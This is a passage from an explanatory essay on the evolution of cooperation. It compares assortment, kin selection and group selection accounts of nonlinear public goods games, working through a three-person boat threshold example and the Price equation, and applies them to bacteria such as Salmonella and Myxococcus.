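Many species probably have both assortment and nonlinear benefits. Bacteria that divide and stay put have relatives as neighbours, whatever the shape of the benefit curve. To separate the two influences, an experimenter can regroup the organisms at random every generation and see whether cooperators persist. If they do, the benefit curve is sufficient under those conditions. The experiment doesn't show what maintains cooperation in the same species in soil or in a gut, where groups aren't randomly re-formed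 each generation.

The two influences can also be combined in one model. If the boat's players have the constant assortment that Cooney and colleagues describe, with a probability F that both partners are of a player's own type, the difference between the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, in units of b, becomes

F + (1 − F) · 2x(1 − x) − c/b.

With c/b = 0.32, raising F from 0 to 0.1 increases the stable frequency of cooperators from 80 to 86 per cent and the proportion of individuals who receive the benefit from 90 to 94 per cent. Archetti and Scheuring likewise report that, in general, relatedness makes it easier for a mixture to exist but has little effect on how much of the public good an existing mixture produces. When benefits are nonlinear, relatedness may not always help. Archetti and colleagues cite Matessi and Karlin (1984) in support of this point and treat the general question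 as open.

### Self-destructive *Salmonella*

Archetti and Scheuring's main example of a doubtful appeal to assortment is a 2008 study of *Salmonella typhimurium* by Martin Ackermann and colleagues. According to Evolution and Medicine Review (2008), some of the bacteria in the gut cavity invade the surrounding tissue and provoke inflammation. The invaders almost certainly die, but the inflammation eliminates competing species, which benefits the *Salmonella* that stayed behind. Ackermann and colleagues called this self-destructive cooperation.

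Invaders and survivors can be genetically identical. Random differences in gene activity (phenotypic noise) determine which cells invade. If a gene made every carrier invade, no carriers would be left to benefit, so the behaviour can evolve only if some carriers do not invade. In Ackermann and colleagues' model, it also requires assortment, meaning that bacteria more likely to self-destruct must have access to more of the public good on average. This can happen when each infection starts from a few cells.

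Archetti and Scheuring reply that, in the study's own results, the benefit shows diminishing returns as the share of self-destructive cells rises. Cooperators and defectors can coexist under diminishing returns without any assortment, so they see no need to invoke it here. (They describe the *Salmonella* cells as bursting to release toxins, but Evolution and Medicine Review gives this as the behaviour of other bacteria, such as *Clostridium difficile*.)

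The reply leaves out a difference between these bacteria and the players in a threshold game. A pivotal contributor in the boat comes out ahead because it loses c but then receives b. A cell that dies receives nothing, and it would have left more descendants by staying in the gut cavity, whatever the shape of the benefit curve. A gene for invading can therefore spread only through surviving cells that also carry it, which is kin selection in the ordinary sense.

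A simple model shows how much depends on the number of founders. Suppose that n unrelated strains found each infection in equal numbers. A fraction q of a strain's cells invade, and the survivors multiply in proportion to Q, the average of q over all strains in the gut. The strain's output is then proportional to (1 − q)Q. A small increase in q reduces this output at a rate of Q, because fewer cells survive, and raises it at a rate of (1 − q)/n, because each strain makes up one nth of the average. When all strains are alike, the loss and the gain balance at

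q = 1/(n + 1).

A single founding strain would sacrifice half its cells, nine strains would each sacrifice a tenth of theirs, and a very large number of strains would sacrifice hardly any. In this model the survivors' benefit is linear in Q, so the sacrifice doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

In this model, the individuals that die are cells, and a cell shares its gut with far more copies of itself than it would if all the cells in the population were mixed. The cells are therefore assorted, although one could still say that the strains are not, since they come together at random. Archetti and Scheuring are right that the presence of both cell types doesn't prove assortment, but their explanation needs a cooperator that lives to share the benefit. None of the nine studies of cell populations that Archetti and colleagues list in the first version of their preprint is of *Salmonella*.

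### Predation by *Myxococcus xanthus*

In *The Limits of Our Explanation*, the philosopher Saira Khan (2024) applies the argument to a case in which the cooperators can survive. Her example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that feeds on other microbes. Its cells move in swarms and secrete enzymes and other substances that kill their prey and break it open. The nutrients spill out, and cells that secreted nothing could also absorb them.

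Khan finds that the usual explanations don't fit this behaviour well. The bacteria can recognise kin through a surface protein called TraA, and cells with matching versions exchange membrane material. But this requires contact, and a cell has little control over enzymes and nutrients that drift away. The known ways of punishing cheats mostly require contact too. Limited movement might keep relatives together, but the groups are genetically mixed. In one study, eight of ten fruiting bodies, the structures in which starving cells form spores, were genetically diverse.

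That diversity is weaker evidence against kin selection than it seems. Khan also reports that fruiting bodies differ from one another much more than cells within the same body do. Cells in the same fruiting body can therefore be closely related compared with the whole population, even if they aren't identical.

Khan then suggests that biologists may be wrong to treat the predation as a linear public goods game, as they often do. If killing prey requires a minimum amount of secretion, a cell may gain directly from its own contribution. Khan notes that kin selection would then not be required but could still be operating, and that nothing in kin selection theory requires benefits to be linear.

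The evidence for a threshold is missing, however, and Khan lists its existence among what researchers still need to establish. Single cells can sometimes kill prey, and swarm density clearly affects growth with some prey species but hardly affects it with others. It is also unknown how much free-riding occurs during predation. For the general claim that biological benefits are nonlinear, Khan relies largely on Archetti and Scheuring, so the paper extends their argument to a new case without testing it independently. Khan also goes too far in stating that cooperation needs no assortment in "any nonlinear public goods game", as the boat with a high cost shows.

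Khan offers another explanation that involves no threshold. Several mutations that disrupt the formation of fruiting bodies also impair predation. If the same genes contribute to both activities, selection for forming spores could maintain the predatory secretions even if free-riders did better during the hunt.

### High costs, large groups and Hamilton's rule

Archetti and colleagues accept that assortment is necessary when the cost is too high for cooperators to persist among strangers. Their example is the sterile workers of social insects, which bear an extreme cost and live in immense groups.

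In the boat at c/b = 0.6, where cooperators disappear if groups form at random, the formula with F gives a stable mixture once assortment exceeds 0.2. At F = 0.25, the population can settle at 63 per cent cooperators. If the same total benefit came in three equal steps, cooperation would need assortment above 0.4. Cooperation still requires assortment in this case, but the threshold halves the amount needed.

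No benefit curve is enough for a completely sterile worker. It has no offspring of its own, so a better-defended or better-fed colony can't raise its personal reproduction. The self-destructive *Salmonella* cells are in the same position, so the concession should extend to them.

Archetti and colleagues also distinguish their claim from a long dispute about whether Hamilton's rule is valid when the effects of helping aren't additive. They think the debate over kin selection has drawn attention away from their point. In their earlier review, Archetti and Scheuring separated the two issues less clearly. They cited experiments on engineered bacteria to argue that the rule predicts little when benefits are nonlinear, because its costs and benefits no longer describe individuals. They preferred game theory, whose costs and benefits they considered easier to measure.

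The two questions are nevertheless independent, and someone who fully accepts Hamilton's rule can also accept that cooperators persist among strangers. In the boat example with c/b = 0.32 and half the population cooperating, a contribution costs 0.32b and brings its maker 0.5b on average, so its net cost is −0.18b. When relatedness is zero, Hamilton's rule is satisfied if the net cost is negative, as it is here. A defender of kin selection can therefore accept this calculation and still deny that a contributor who gains in this way is an altruist.

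## The kin selection account: a direct benefit is not altruism

Kin selection theorists classify a contribution that increases the contributor's own fitness overall as mutual benefit, which in Hamilton's theory can evolve between non-relatives. Whether a contribution does this depends on how common cooperators are.

In the boat game with c/b = 0.32, a contribution changes the contributor's own payoff by 2x(1 − x)b − c on average. When it is pivotal, each of the two partners also receives b, so their combined payoff rises by 4x(1 − x)b on average. If payoffs stand for lifetime offspring, Hamilton's definitions give this classification, in units of b:

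| Frequency of cooperators | Effect on the contributor | Effect on both partners together | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14 | +0.36 | Altruism |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.64 | On the boundary |
| 0.5 | +0.18 | +1.00 | Mutual benefit |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.64 | On the boundary |
| 0.9 | −0.14 | +0.36 | Altruism |

Selection favours cooperators only when their frequency is between 0.2 and 0.8, which is also the only range in which contributing is mutual benefit. The two ranges must coincide because, in random groups, the difference between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors is the effect of a contribution on the contributor. The benefit curve determines the frequencies at which contributing isn't altruism, but no curve, however steep, can make altruism in Hamilton's sense spread in a well-mixed population.

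The altruism in this table appears only when effects are averaged over groups. In any particular boat, a contribution is either pivotal, and everyone gains, or useless, and the contributor loses c while nobody gains. No single contribution helps the partners at the contributor's expense, whereas every contribution does in a linear game with r below n. At a frequency of 0.1, contributing counts as altruism because useless contributions outnumber pivotal ones by more than four to one. At the stable mixture, the average effect on the contributor is zero, so a small change in frequency makes the same act, at the same cost c, either altruistic or mutually beneficial.

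Queller (2016), in *Kin Selection and Its Discontents*, separates two terms that biologists often conflate. Kin selection is a process, whereas inclusive fitness is a method of accounting that adds up an act's effects on the actor and on others, weighting each by the actor's relatedness to the recipient. The method applies to selfish acts as well as helpful ones. By these definitions, inclusive fitness theory covers the boat's stable mixture, but kin selection doesn't produce it. Queller claims only that kin selection explains much of social evolution, and points out that other kin selectionists, Robert Trivers and Richard Alexander, developed the theories of direct and indirect reciprocity.

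### Relatives in all 43 models

Kay and colleagues support the kin selection account with a literature survey. In September 2019 they searched Google Scholar for "evolution of cooperation" and "evolution of altruism" and took the first 100 results for each, for a total of 195 different publications. Of these, 119 contained formal evolutionary models. They then checked whether the helper in each model lost or gained lifetime fitness. Altruism could evolve in 89 of the papers, at least for some parameter values. In another 28, only cooperation evolved, by which they mean help that also benefits the helper. Two papers gave too little information to decide.

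Of the 89 papers, 46 credited relatedness. The other 43 credited something else, such as "network reciprocity", "social diversity" or group selection, and 17 of them denied that relatedness played any part. Kay and colleagues found that individuals reproduced and interacted locally in all 43 models, so relatives met more often than expected by chance. They found the same in ten papers on "spatial selection" by Martin Nowak and colleagues, three of which were among the 43.

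The terms used in these models can make it hard to see that the players are related. In one simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues, a player on a grid tries to "enforce its strategy" on a neighbour, with a chance of success that depends on their scores. In biological terms, an individual dies and the clonal offspring of a successful neighbour tends to take its place, so neighbours are often close kin. "Kin" can also mean individuals whose behaviour descends from the same source, since Kay and colleagues treat the inherited variant as a learned behaviour in 23 of the 43 papers.

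The survey is good evidence that models with local reproduction and interaction don't offer an alternative to relatedness. It provides very little evidence about nonlinear games in random groups, because its first sorting step removes them. If contributors gain from contributing, that step classifies the paper as cooperation and excludes it from the 89 papers.

Kay and colleagues list no paper by Archetti or Scheuring in their tables. They do list a 2009 analysis by Souza, Pacheco and Santos of the n-person snowdrift game, in which drivers stuck behind a snowdrift all get home if enough of them shovel, and Fletcher and Zwick's 2004 paper "Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups". They classify both as cooperation. In all, they classify eleven papers with "altruism" in their titles this way, which suggests how differently biologists use the word.

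A few of the 43 do use nonlinear games, but in populations with spatial or network structure. One is Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 paper on a two-player game, "Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game." So finding relatives in a nonlinear model doesn't establish that cooperation depends on them.

The result of 43 out of 43 also follows partly from the definition of altruism. If an act lowers its performer's lifetime fitness and still spreads, carriers of the gene must be receiving more help than non-carriers, which is what positive relatedness means. Any apparent case of altruism spreading without relatedness would therefore have been misclassified. The survey also showed that many theorists had not recognised the relatedness in their own models, which does not follow from the definition. Kay and colleagues inferred from each model's assumptions whether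 the act raised or lowered its performer's lifetime fitness, since calculating this can be very difficult.

### Three ways to divide up the same payoff

Whether an act is altruistic depends on its cost, which can be defined in more than one way when benefits are nonlinear. Theorists have used different definitions to build different versions of Hamilton's rule. Below, capital letters stand for the effects that enter the rule, while b and c remain the payoffs in the boat example.

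In 1985 Queller added a term for synergy between two players. A cooperator pays C and gives its partner B, and if both cooperate, each receives a further amount D, which may be negative. The trait spreads if

rB − C + qD > 0,

where q is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives this probability as r + (1 − r)x. It equals x when relatedness is zero, so synergy can favour cooperation between strangers. Suppose two hunters catch nothing alone, but each gains 1 when both hunt, at a cost of 0.32. Then B = 0, D = 1 and C = 0.32, and unrelated cooperators increase whenever they make up more than 32 per cent of the population. A version of Hamilton's rule thus allowed for nonlinear cooperation without relatives decades before the present dispute.

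Larger groups need more synergy terms. In the boat, a lone rower achieves nothing, so B = 0 and the whole benefit is synergy. Each pair of rowers adds b to everyone's payoff. Three rowers make three pairs, so a further term subtracts 2b when all three row. In random groups, these terms give cooperators 2x(1 − x)b more than defectors on average. The cost C is 0.32b at every frequency.

Marshall (2014), in *Generalizations of Hamilton's rule applied to non-additive public goods games*, puts every departure from linearity into one quantity, so that the form of the rule doesn't change with group size. The rule becomes

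rB − C + β > 0,

where B and C are averages and β is the slope of the line relating the synergy an individual receives to its own type. With only two types, β is the average synergy that cooperators receive minus the average that defectors receive. Marshall applies the rule to the game with diminishing or increasing returns that Hauert and colleagues had studied, in groups of random size. A group starts with one founder. At each step another individual joins with a fixed probability, and otherwise the group stops growing. Newcomers either match the founder's type or come at random from the population.

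In Marshall's linear case, each contribution produces b, which the group divides equally. If the probability of another member joining is one half, the average group has two members. But half the founders remain alone and keep the whole benefit, so a founder gets back about 0.69b from its own contribution on average, rather than the 0.5b it would get in a group of two. A founder that cooperates among non-relatives therefore gains if c is below 0.69b. Variation in group size alone can thus make cooperation directly beneficial even when it would look like a sacrifice based on the average group size.

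The version that most inclusive fitness theorists now use comes from a 1992 paper by Queller and has no synergy term. It uses a linear regression of fitness on an individual's own genotype and its partners' genotypes. The cost C is the slope for the individual's own genotype with the sign reversed, and the benefit B is the slope for its partners' genotypes. The rule rB − C > 0 then holds exactly for any benefit curve, but B and C may change with the gene's frequency. For the boat with random groups, these slopes are the effects in the first table of this section.

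All three versions give the same direction of selection. For random groups with a cooperator frequency of one half, they divide the cooperators' advantage as follows, in units of b.

| Version of the rule | Cost to the contributor | Synergy term | Advantage of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benefit counted as synergy | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Synergy measured from a linear game with the same total benefit | −0.013 | 0.167 | 0.18 |
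| Regression version | −0.18 | None | 0.18 |

The second row uses Marshall's single synergy term, with each contributor adding b/3 in the linear baseline. The boat and its payoffs are the same in every row, but a reader who judged altruism by the sign of the cost would call the rower an altruist only in the first row. Kay and colleagues define the cost as the average effect of the gene on its bearer's fitness, which corresponds to the third row. This choice is reasonable because it includes everything the contributor gets back from its own act.

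### Does a completely general rule predict anything?

van Veelen accepts that the regression version always gives the right direction of selection, but denies that this makes it the right description. Infinitely many other rules are just as general. The simplest ignores partners altogether and states that a gene spreads if its carriers have more offspring on average than other individuals. It is never wrong, yet nobody would use it to explain why a worker bee helps her mother, because it leaves out the relatives who receive the help. By the same reasoning, van Veelen argues, biologists shouldn't describe synergy with a rule that has no place for it.

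A simulation by Van Veelen of a non-social trait illustrates the problem. Each individual had a genetic score between 0 and 1, and fitness depended only on the square of that score. There were 2,500 parents at each of eleven scores. A straight line fitted to their offspring numbers had a slope of 0.984, although the score had no linear effect. Adding a squared term gave estimates of 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared effect, both close to the true values. Both models reproduced the change in the average score exactly, so we cannot use that match to tell which model is right.

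Van Veelen takes variation in supposedly constant costs and benefits with the makeup of the population as a sign that the model is wrong. In the boat example, the regression cost is 0.14b when a tenth of the population cooperates and −0.18b when half does. A biologist who measured the cost only at the lower frequency and treated it as fixed would conclude that cooperation among strangers must always disappear. In the version with synergy terms, the payoffs stay constant and only the terms for who meets whom change.

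The general rule that van Veelen proposes has the form

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … > c,

with as many benefits as the fitness function needs. Each has its own measure of how the relevant combination of genotypes is associated with the actor's genotype. Hamilton's original rule is the case with one benefit, and Queller's 1985 rule is the case with two. The additional coefficients labelled r needn't vanish among strangers, as Queller's q shows.

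This dispute is older than the 2025 paper. Van Veelen argued in *A rule is not a rule if it changes* (2011) that Queller's rule covers every two-player game with two strategies, while an extension by Marshall covered only a small subset of three-player games. Marshall's later version answers that objection by using a single synergy term. Only its details change from case to case, which Marshall considers true of any rule about selection. But Marshall also concedes that this generality makes the rule less useful for causal explanation, since partners' genes help cause the synergy but don't appear as a predictor in its regression.

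*eLife* published van Veelen's 2025 paper along with its reviews. One anonymous reviewer defended what the reviewer called the majority view, that Hamilton's rule is already "a fully general and exact result". On this view, the rule doesn't need extra terms to improve its fit. A second reviewer largely agreed with van Veelen but noted that defenders of the regression version use the slopes to describe a given population and don't see themselves as doing statistical inference. This reviewer thought problems arise when they go on to make predictions or causal claims, which even the words "benefit" and "cost" suggest.

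The majority view that Hamilton's rule is exact is correct, and van Veelen doesn't dispute it. But if costs and benefits are regression slopes, no result could violate the rule. In answering the reviewers, van Veelen points to twelve studies, collected in a 2014 review by Andrew Bourke, that explicitly tested it. Researchers can test the rule only if they define costs and benefits another way, for instance by what would have happened had the individual acted differently. This matters when interpreting the experiments that tested Hamilton's rule in microbes.

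Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, makes a related criticism of the regression version. Calculating the slopes requires knowing how the trait's frequency changed, so the rule yields no new predictions. Allen adds that van Veelen's version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either. Its advantage is that its parameters describe the interaction better. In the boat example, the predictions come from the payoffs and the assumption of random grouping. Anyone who knows both can calculate the regression cost at every frequency and find the equilibria at 0.2 and 0.8. The lack of predictions is therefore a problem for people who have one generation's data and no model of the interaction.

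The first *eLife* reviewer, who was more favourable, doubted that field biologists could estimate all the additional parameters. They rarely estimate even the three in Hamilton's rule, and usually test the theory by comparing groups or species that differ in relatedness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* also defends the approach by its results, citing testable predictions about sex allocation, parasite virulence and signals between parents and offspring. Those successes support using relatedness as a guide, but they don't show that fixed costs and benefits are adequate for strongly nonlinear interactions.

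Queller sets aside whether Hamilton's rule is exact and uses it, with ordinary family relatedness, as a reasonable guide when selection isn't too strong and effects aren't too far from additive. A sharp threshold violates the second condition. Even among siblings, fixed costs and benefits may not determine the outcome. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* shows that the classical rule correctly predicts when full cooperation is stable if each sibling can bear a cost to benefit the other. More general prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting always gives a player the higher payoff but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, can instead have two stable outcomes or a lasting mixture of cooperation and defection.

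### A social dilemma without altruism

Archetti and colleagues can answer that calling cooperation a direct benefit rather than altruism doesn't remove the dilemma. In a boat with two rowers and a passenger, the passenger still does better than the rowers, so we still have to explain why such passengers don't take over, which is the usual puzzle about public goods.

The stable mixture is also inefficient. About 10 per cent of boats have too few rowers to move, and 51 per cent have a third rower whose effort adds nothing. Individual advantage thus leads the population to a lower average payoff than full cooperation would give, a situation theorists call a social dilemma.

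Both observations are right, but neither makes the rower an altruist in Hamilton's sense. A rower who stopped rowing would not get the passenger's payoff, because the boat would stop and the rower would get nothing. And mutual benefit can be inefficient, because selection among strangers doesn't depend on what a pivotal rower provides to the others.

The kin selection reply also has a limitation. A biologist can't classify a secreted enzyme or a group hunt as a "mutual benefit" without first calculating how often a contribution makes the difference, which depends on the benefit curve, the group size and the frequency of cooperators. The work on nonlinear public goods shows how to do that calculation.

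### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both sides can agree on the expression 2x(1 − x)b − c, on its equilibria, and on the need for relatives when helpers have no offspring of their own. To decide whether cooperation is costly, one side compares a contributor with the defectors in its group, while the other compares it with how it would have done without contributing. Similarly, the choice between a synergy term and a frequency-dependent cost affects how the boat example is described but doesn't change the outcome for the crew.

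How organisms form groups is a factual question. Kay and colleagues argue that most if not all populations have some limit on genetic mixing, so kin selection influences most social traits to some extent. If they are right, few species closely match the idealised well-mixed population. Even then, a small amount of assortment may shift a mixture of cooperators and defectors that would exist without it, so relatedness isn't necessarily what keeps cooperators in the population.

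Whether contributors in real populations gain or lose by contributing is another factual question. Among strangers, at the boat's stable mixture, a cooperator that stopped contributing would on average neither gain nor lose. With the constant assortment described earlier and F = 0.1, the stable frequency would be 86 per cent, and a cooperator that stopped would gain 0.10b. Contributing would then involve a real personal loss, which relatedness would make up for. An experimenter could in principle tell the two cases apart by preventing some individuals from contributing while leaving their partners unchanged.

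Comparing helpers with non-helpers isn't enough. Queller notes that social insects that become workers may be in poorer condition to begin with, so a non-worker's success is a bad guide to what a worker would have achieved alone.

A trait that is not altruistic now may also have been altruistic when it first arose. Even if contributing in the boat now gives the contributor a net benefit, the first cooperators would have been altruists by Hamilton's definition while they were below the 20 per cent barrier.

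## The group selection account: random groups are still groups

Supporters of group selection describe the boat's crew as one of many temporary crews of three that form at random. Passengers do better than rowers in every mixed crew, but crews with enough rowers leave more offspring. The offspring then mix and form new crews. On this description, Archetti and Scheuring did without assortment but still relied on group selection, in a form that theorists had worked out by the mid-1970s.

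The biologist David Sloan Wilson has long defended multilevel selection theory, which separates selection within groups from selection between them. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), he argues that a public good can't give its producers an advantage within their own group, because non-producers receive it too. Even if making the good doesn't lower a producer's fitness, producers do only as well as non-producers in the same group. If producers spread, groups with more of them must be contributing more to the next generation.

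### Groups that last part of a lifetime

Group selection had a poor reputation when Wilson took it up. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals keep their numbers below what their habitat can support, to avoid overexploiting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups was too weak to produce much altruism. Selfish individuals would out-reproduce altruists inside each group, a problem Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within". The models that avoided this problem generally needed small, isolated groups that often went extinct.

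*A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson 1976), a thesis built around a 1975 paper, uses a different kind of group. A deme is a population whose members mate at random. Most organisms disperse during one short stage of life, which determines the size of the deme, but they feed, compete and escape predators in much smaller areas. A caterpillar stays on one or a few plants, while the butterfly it becomes crosses whole fields. Wilson called the local sets of interacting individuals trait groups. A deme containing many trait groups is a structured deme.

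Matessi and Jayakar, and Cohen and Eshel, published related models in 1976. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, find that both use the same definition of altruism, in which an altruist does worse than the non-altruists in any mixed group and each additional altruist raises the group's total output.

The boat meets only half of this definition. Rowers do worse than passengers in every mixed crew, but the first and third rowers each lower the crew's total payoff. With b = 1 and c = 0.32, the total is 0 with no rowers, −0.32 with one, 2.36 with two and 2.04 with three. A gentler S-shaped benefit can meet both halves. If the first, second and third contributors add 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25 to each member's benefit, the group gains 0.375, 1.5 and 0.75, each more than the cost. Selection between groups can act in either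 case, because it requires only that groups differ in output.

### Weak and strong altruism

In Wilson's model, each carrier of a trait changes its own fitness by f_d and the fitness of every other group member by f_r. These amounts don't depend on what the others do, so the model is linear. Whether the trait spreads depends on how carriers are distributed among groups. The ten-player linear game with c = 1, in which f_d is r/10 − 1 and f_r is r/10, can illustrate this.

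| Distribution of the two types | Condition for the trait to spread | r = 12 (f_d = 0.2, f_r = 1.2) | r = 3 (f_d = −0.7, f_r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same composition in every group | f_d > f_r | Declines | Declines |
| Random groups | f_d > 0 | Spreads | Declines |
| Only one type in each group | f_d + 9f_r > 0 | Spreads | Spreads |

When r is 12, contributing is weak altruism, because it raises the contributor's fitness but raises its group mates' fitness more. When r is 3, it is strong altruism, because the contributor ends up with fewer offspring than if it had not contributed. Selection in random groups favours weak altruism but never strong altruism, which needs more variation between groups than chance produces.

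Kin selection theorists call weak altruism "mutual benefit", so the two schools agree here about which traits spread in random groups and differ only over the name. In the boat example, rowing is weak altruism when between 20 and 80 per cent of the population rows.

Wilson gives an example with more variation than chance would produce. Several unrelated females each lay e eggs in the same place, and the larvae mingle. Each larva shares its group with e − 1 siblings, and a helpful trait spreads if f_d + (e − 1)f_r is positive. With ten eggs per female, the trait can spread even if a larva gives up almost nine times what it provides to each neighbour. Wilson held that this fell outside the traditional concept of kin selection because the larvae mix before they interact, but it counts as kin selection under the broader meaning of relatedness that Hamilton had adopted by 1975.

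Wilson concluded in the thesis that structured demes allow weak altruism to evolve routinely, and that the strongest form of the process is "conceptually identical to kin selection". He also thought that the focus on altruism had misdirected the whole controversy, and that the fundamental question was whether populations maximise their collective fitness, by either selfish or altruistic means.

### Splitting selection in two with the Price equation

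In the early 1970s George Price derived an equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them. For groups of equal size it reads

W̄ · Δx = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Wᵢ · Δpᵢ].

Here W̄ is the average fitness in the population and Δx is the change in the frequency of cooperators over one generation. Wᵢ is the average fitness in a group with i cooperators, pᵢ is the share of cooperators in that group, and Δpᵢ is the change in this share when the members reproduce. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to leave more offspring. The last term averages the changes inside groups, giving more weight to groups that produce more offspring.

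We can apply the equation to the boat at its stable mixture by assuming that each individual's number of offspring is one plus its payoff from the game. The baseline of one keeps these numbers positive and affects neither part of the equation.

| Rowers in the crew | Share of crews | Offspring of the whole crew | Rowers among the crew | Rowers among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3.00 | 0% | 0% |
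| 1 | 9.6% | 2.68 | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 5.36 | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 5.04 | 100% | 100% |

The product of fitness per member and share of rowers averages 1.3461 over all crews, while the product of the two averages is 1.64 × 0.8 = 1.3120. The between-group part is the covariance, which is the difference between these two figures, +0.0341. In every mixed crew, whether it has one rower or two, Wᵢ · Δpᵢ is −0.0711. Since 48 per cent of crews are mixed, the within-group part is 0.48 × −0.0711 = −0.0341. The two parts cancel, so the frequency of rowers stays at 80 per cent.

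With b = 1, the between-group part at any frequency x is x(1 − x)[2x(1 − x) − c/3], and the within-group part is −x(1 − x) · 2c/3.

| Frequency of cooperators | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0066 | −0.0192 | −0.0126 |
| 0.2 | +0.0341 | −0.0341 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.0983 | −0.0533 | +0.0450 |
| 0.8 | +0.0341 | −0.0341 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.0066 | −0.0192 | −0.0126 |
| 0.95 | −0.0006 | −0.0101 | −0.0107 |

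Selection between groups works against cooperators when their frequency is above about 94 per cent, because most extra rowers then join crews that already have enough. The population's average payoff peaks at that same frequency. Selection between groups also works against cooperators below about 6 per cent, because most rowers are then the only one in their boat and just lower their crew's payoff.

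Random groups also produce selection between groups when benefits are linear. In the ten-player game with r = 3, the between-group part is 0.2x(1 − x) and the within-group part is −0.9x(1 − x). Selection between groups therefore offsets only two-ninths of selection within groups at every frequency, and cooperators always decline. A threshold changes this balance by making the difference in output between groups depend on how common cooperators are. Group selection theorists are right that selection between groups occurs in the boat example, but it would not produce a stable mixture if the benefit were linear.

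### Why groups of strangers differ

Random crews differ even though relatedness is zero, because three independent draws from the population don't always give the same number of rowers. The variance among crews in the share of rowers is x(1 − x)/n, which is 0.053 in the boat example.

A rower's crew contains 2.6 rowers on average and a passenger's crew contains 1.6, because a rower counts towards its own crew's total. One individual has less effect on the share of cooperators as groups grow, and very large random groups all have almost the same share.

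Small groups vary in their number of cooperators unless something distributes cooperators evenly. If 80 per cent of a population cooperated and every group of five had exactly four cooperators, all groups would have the same output and defectors would gain at every threshold. But each defector would then have four cooperating partners and each cooperator only three, which is negative assortment. Without assortment, small groups therefore always have some variation for group selection to act on.

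### Groups that replace other groups

In the boat example, crews never fight or displace one another. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) adds direct competition between groups to a threshold game. Its motivating example is lions, which encircle large prey together and defend territories against neighbouring prides, though some hang back and are not punished for it.

The simulations used groups of five, and each individual inherited a probability of joining the hunt. Individuals competed as in the ordinary threshold game. Groups also competed, so members of a group with a higher average payoff could replace those of one with a lower average. In some runs groups formed at random, and in others individuals stayed at fixed sites among the same neighbours.

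Cooperation collapsed once the cost passed a limit, but competition between groups prevented this sudden collapse as long as every member had to take part in the territorial contest. In random groups, group competition increased cooperation, but defectors persisted unless the hunt needed all five members. When groups had fixed sites and only groups competed, average cooperation settled exactly at the threshold.

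The boat's payoffs show why group selection need not favour the most cooperative groups. A crew of two rowers and a passenger earns 0.787 per member, while a crew of three rowers earns 0.68, so the crew with the passenger would tend to win a contest. If selection acted only through contests between random crews, only the between-group part of the Price equation would remain, and the population could settle at 94 per cent rowers. Unlike randomly formed crews, a group that stays together can keep the ideal composition of two rowers and one passenger.

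Boza and Számadó conclude that laggards can benefit their group by saving effort that would achieve nothing. When joining the territorial contest was also voluntary and costly, random groups divided labour at intermediate costs, with some individuals hunting, others defending the territory, and none doing both. The sudden collapse of cooperation at high costs also returned in these groups.

These simulations involve a stronger kind of group selection than the boat example does. Rowers and passengers coexist in the boat without any contest between crews, so coexistence in nature isn't evidence that groups displace one another.

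### A model without demes

Károlyi and Scheuring (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, concede that critics can describe the standard threshold model as multilevel selection, because its groups form simultaneously in large numbers and their success determines how many offspring each type leaves. They add that this reading casts doubt on the model's realism, because biologists don't consider multilevel selection widespread.

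In their alternative, each individual plays the game with a random set of neighbours and keeps its payoff. Two individuals then meet at random from the whole population, which is so large that they almost certainly come from different neighbourhoods. The second replaces the first with probability

1/2 + (s/2) · (payoff of the second − payoff of the first)/Δ,

where s is the strength of selection, between 0 and 1, and Δ is the largest payoff difference the game allows. In the boat, Δ is 1.32b. With s = 0.6, a rower from a successful crew replaces a passenger from a failed one with probability 0.65, while a passenger from a successful crew replaces a rower from a failed one with probability 0.8.

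A meeting can change the number of cooperators only if the two individuals differ. A defector meets a potential cooperating replacement with probability x(1 − x), and a cooperator meets a potential defecting one with the same probability. The halves in the formula therefore cancel, and the expected change in the number of cooperators per meeting is

x(1 − x) · (s/Δ) · [W(C) − W(D)].

Apart from a constant that sets the speed, this is the replicator equation for random groups, so the equilibria are the same. So is the condition for coexistence at an intermediate threshold, that the highest probability of being pivotal exceeds c/b:

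(n − 1 choose k − 1) · mᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > c/b, with m = (k − 1)/(n − 1).

For the boat, the left side is 1/2, as before. (The manuscript omits the binomial coefficient and uses the exponent k instead of k − 1. That would put the limit at 0.125, which contradicts the manuscript's payoff equation.) In simulations with 2,000 individuals, Károlyi and Scheuring found equilibria very close to those the equation predicts.

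The two models agree because they use the same random sampling of partners, which determines the two average payoffs. Only these averages matter, since the chance of replacement rises linearly with the payoff difference. The new model also shows that coexistence doesn't require a whole population to divide into groups at once.

Whether it also removes group selection depends on what counts as a group. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that multilevel selection requires at least approximately separate groups. On a grid where each individual interacts with its four nearest neighbours, every individual is the centre of its own neighbourhood. Treating each neighbourhood as a group would count everyone's offspring five times, and most of what affects a neighbour's success would lie outside the group. The Price equation does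 not apply directly, because it requires each individual to belong to only one group.

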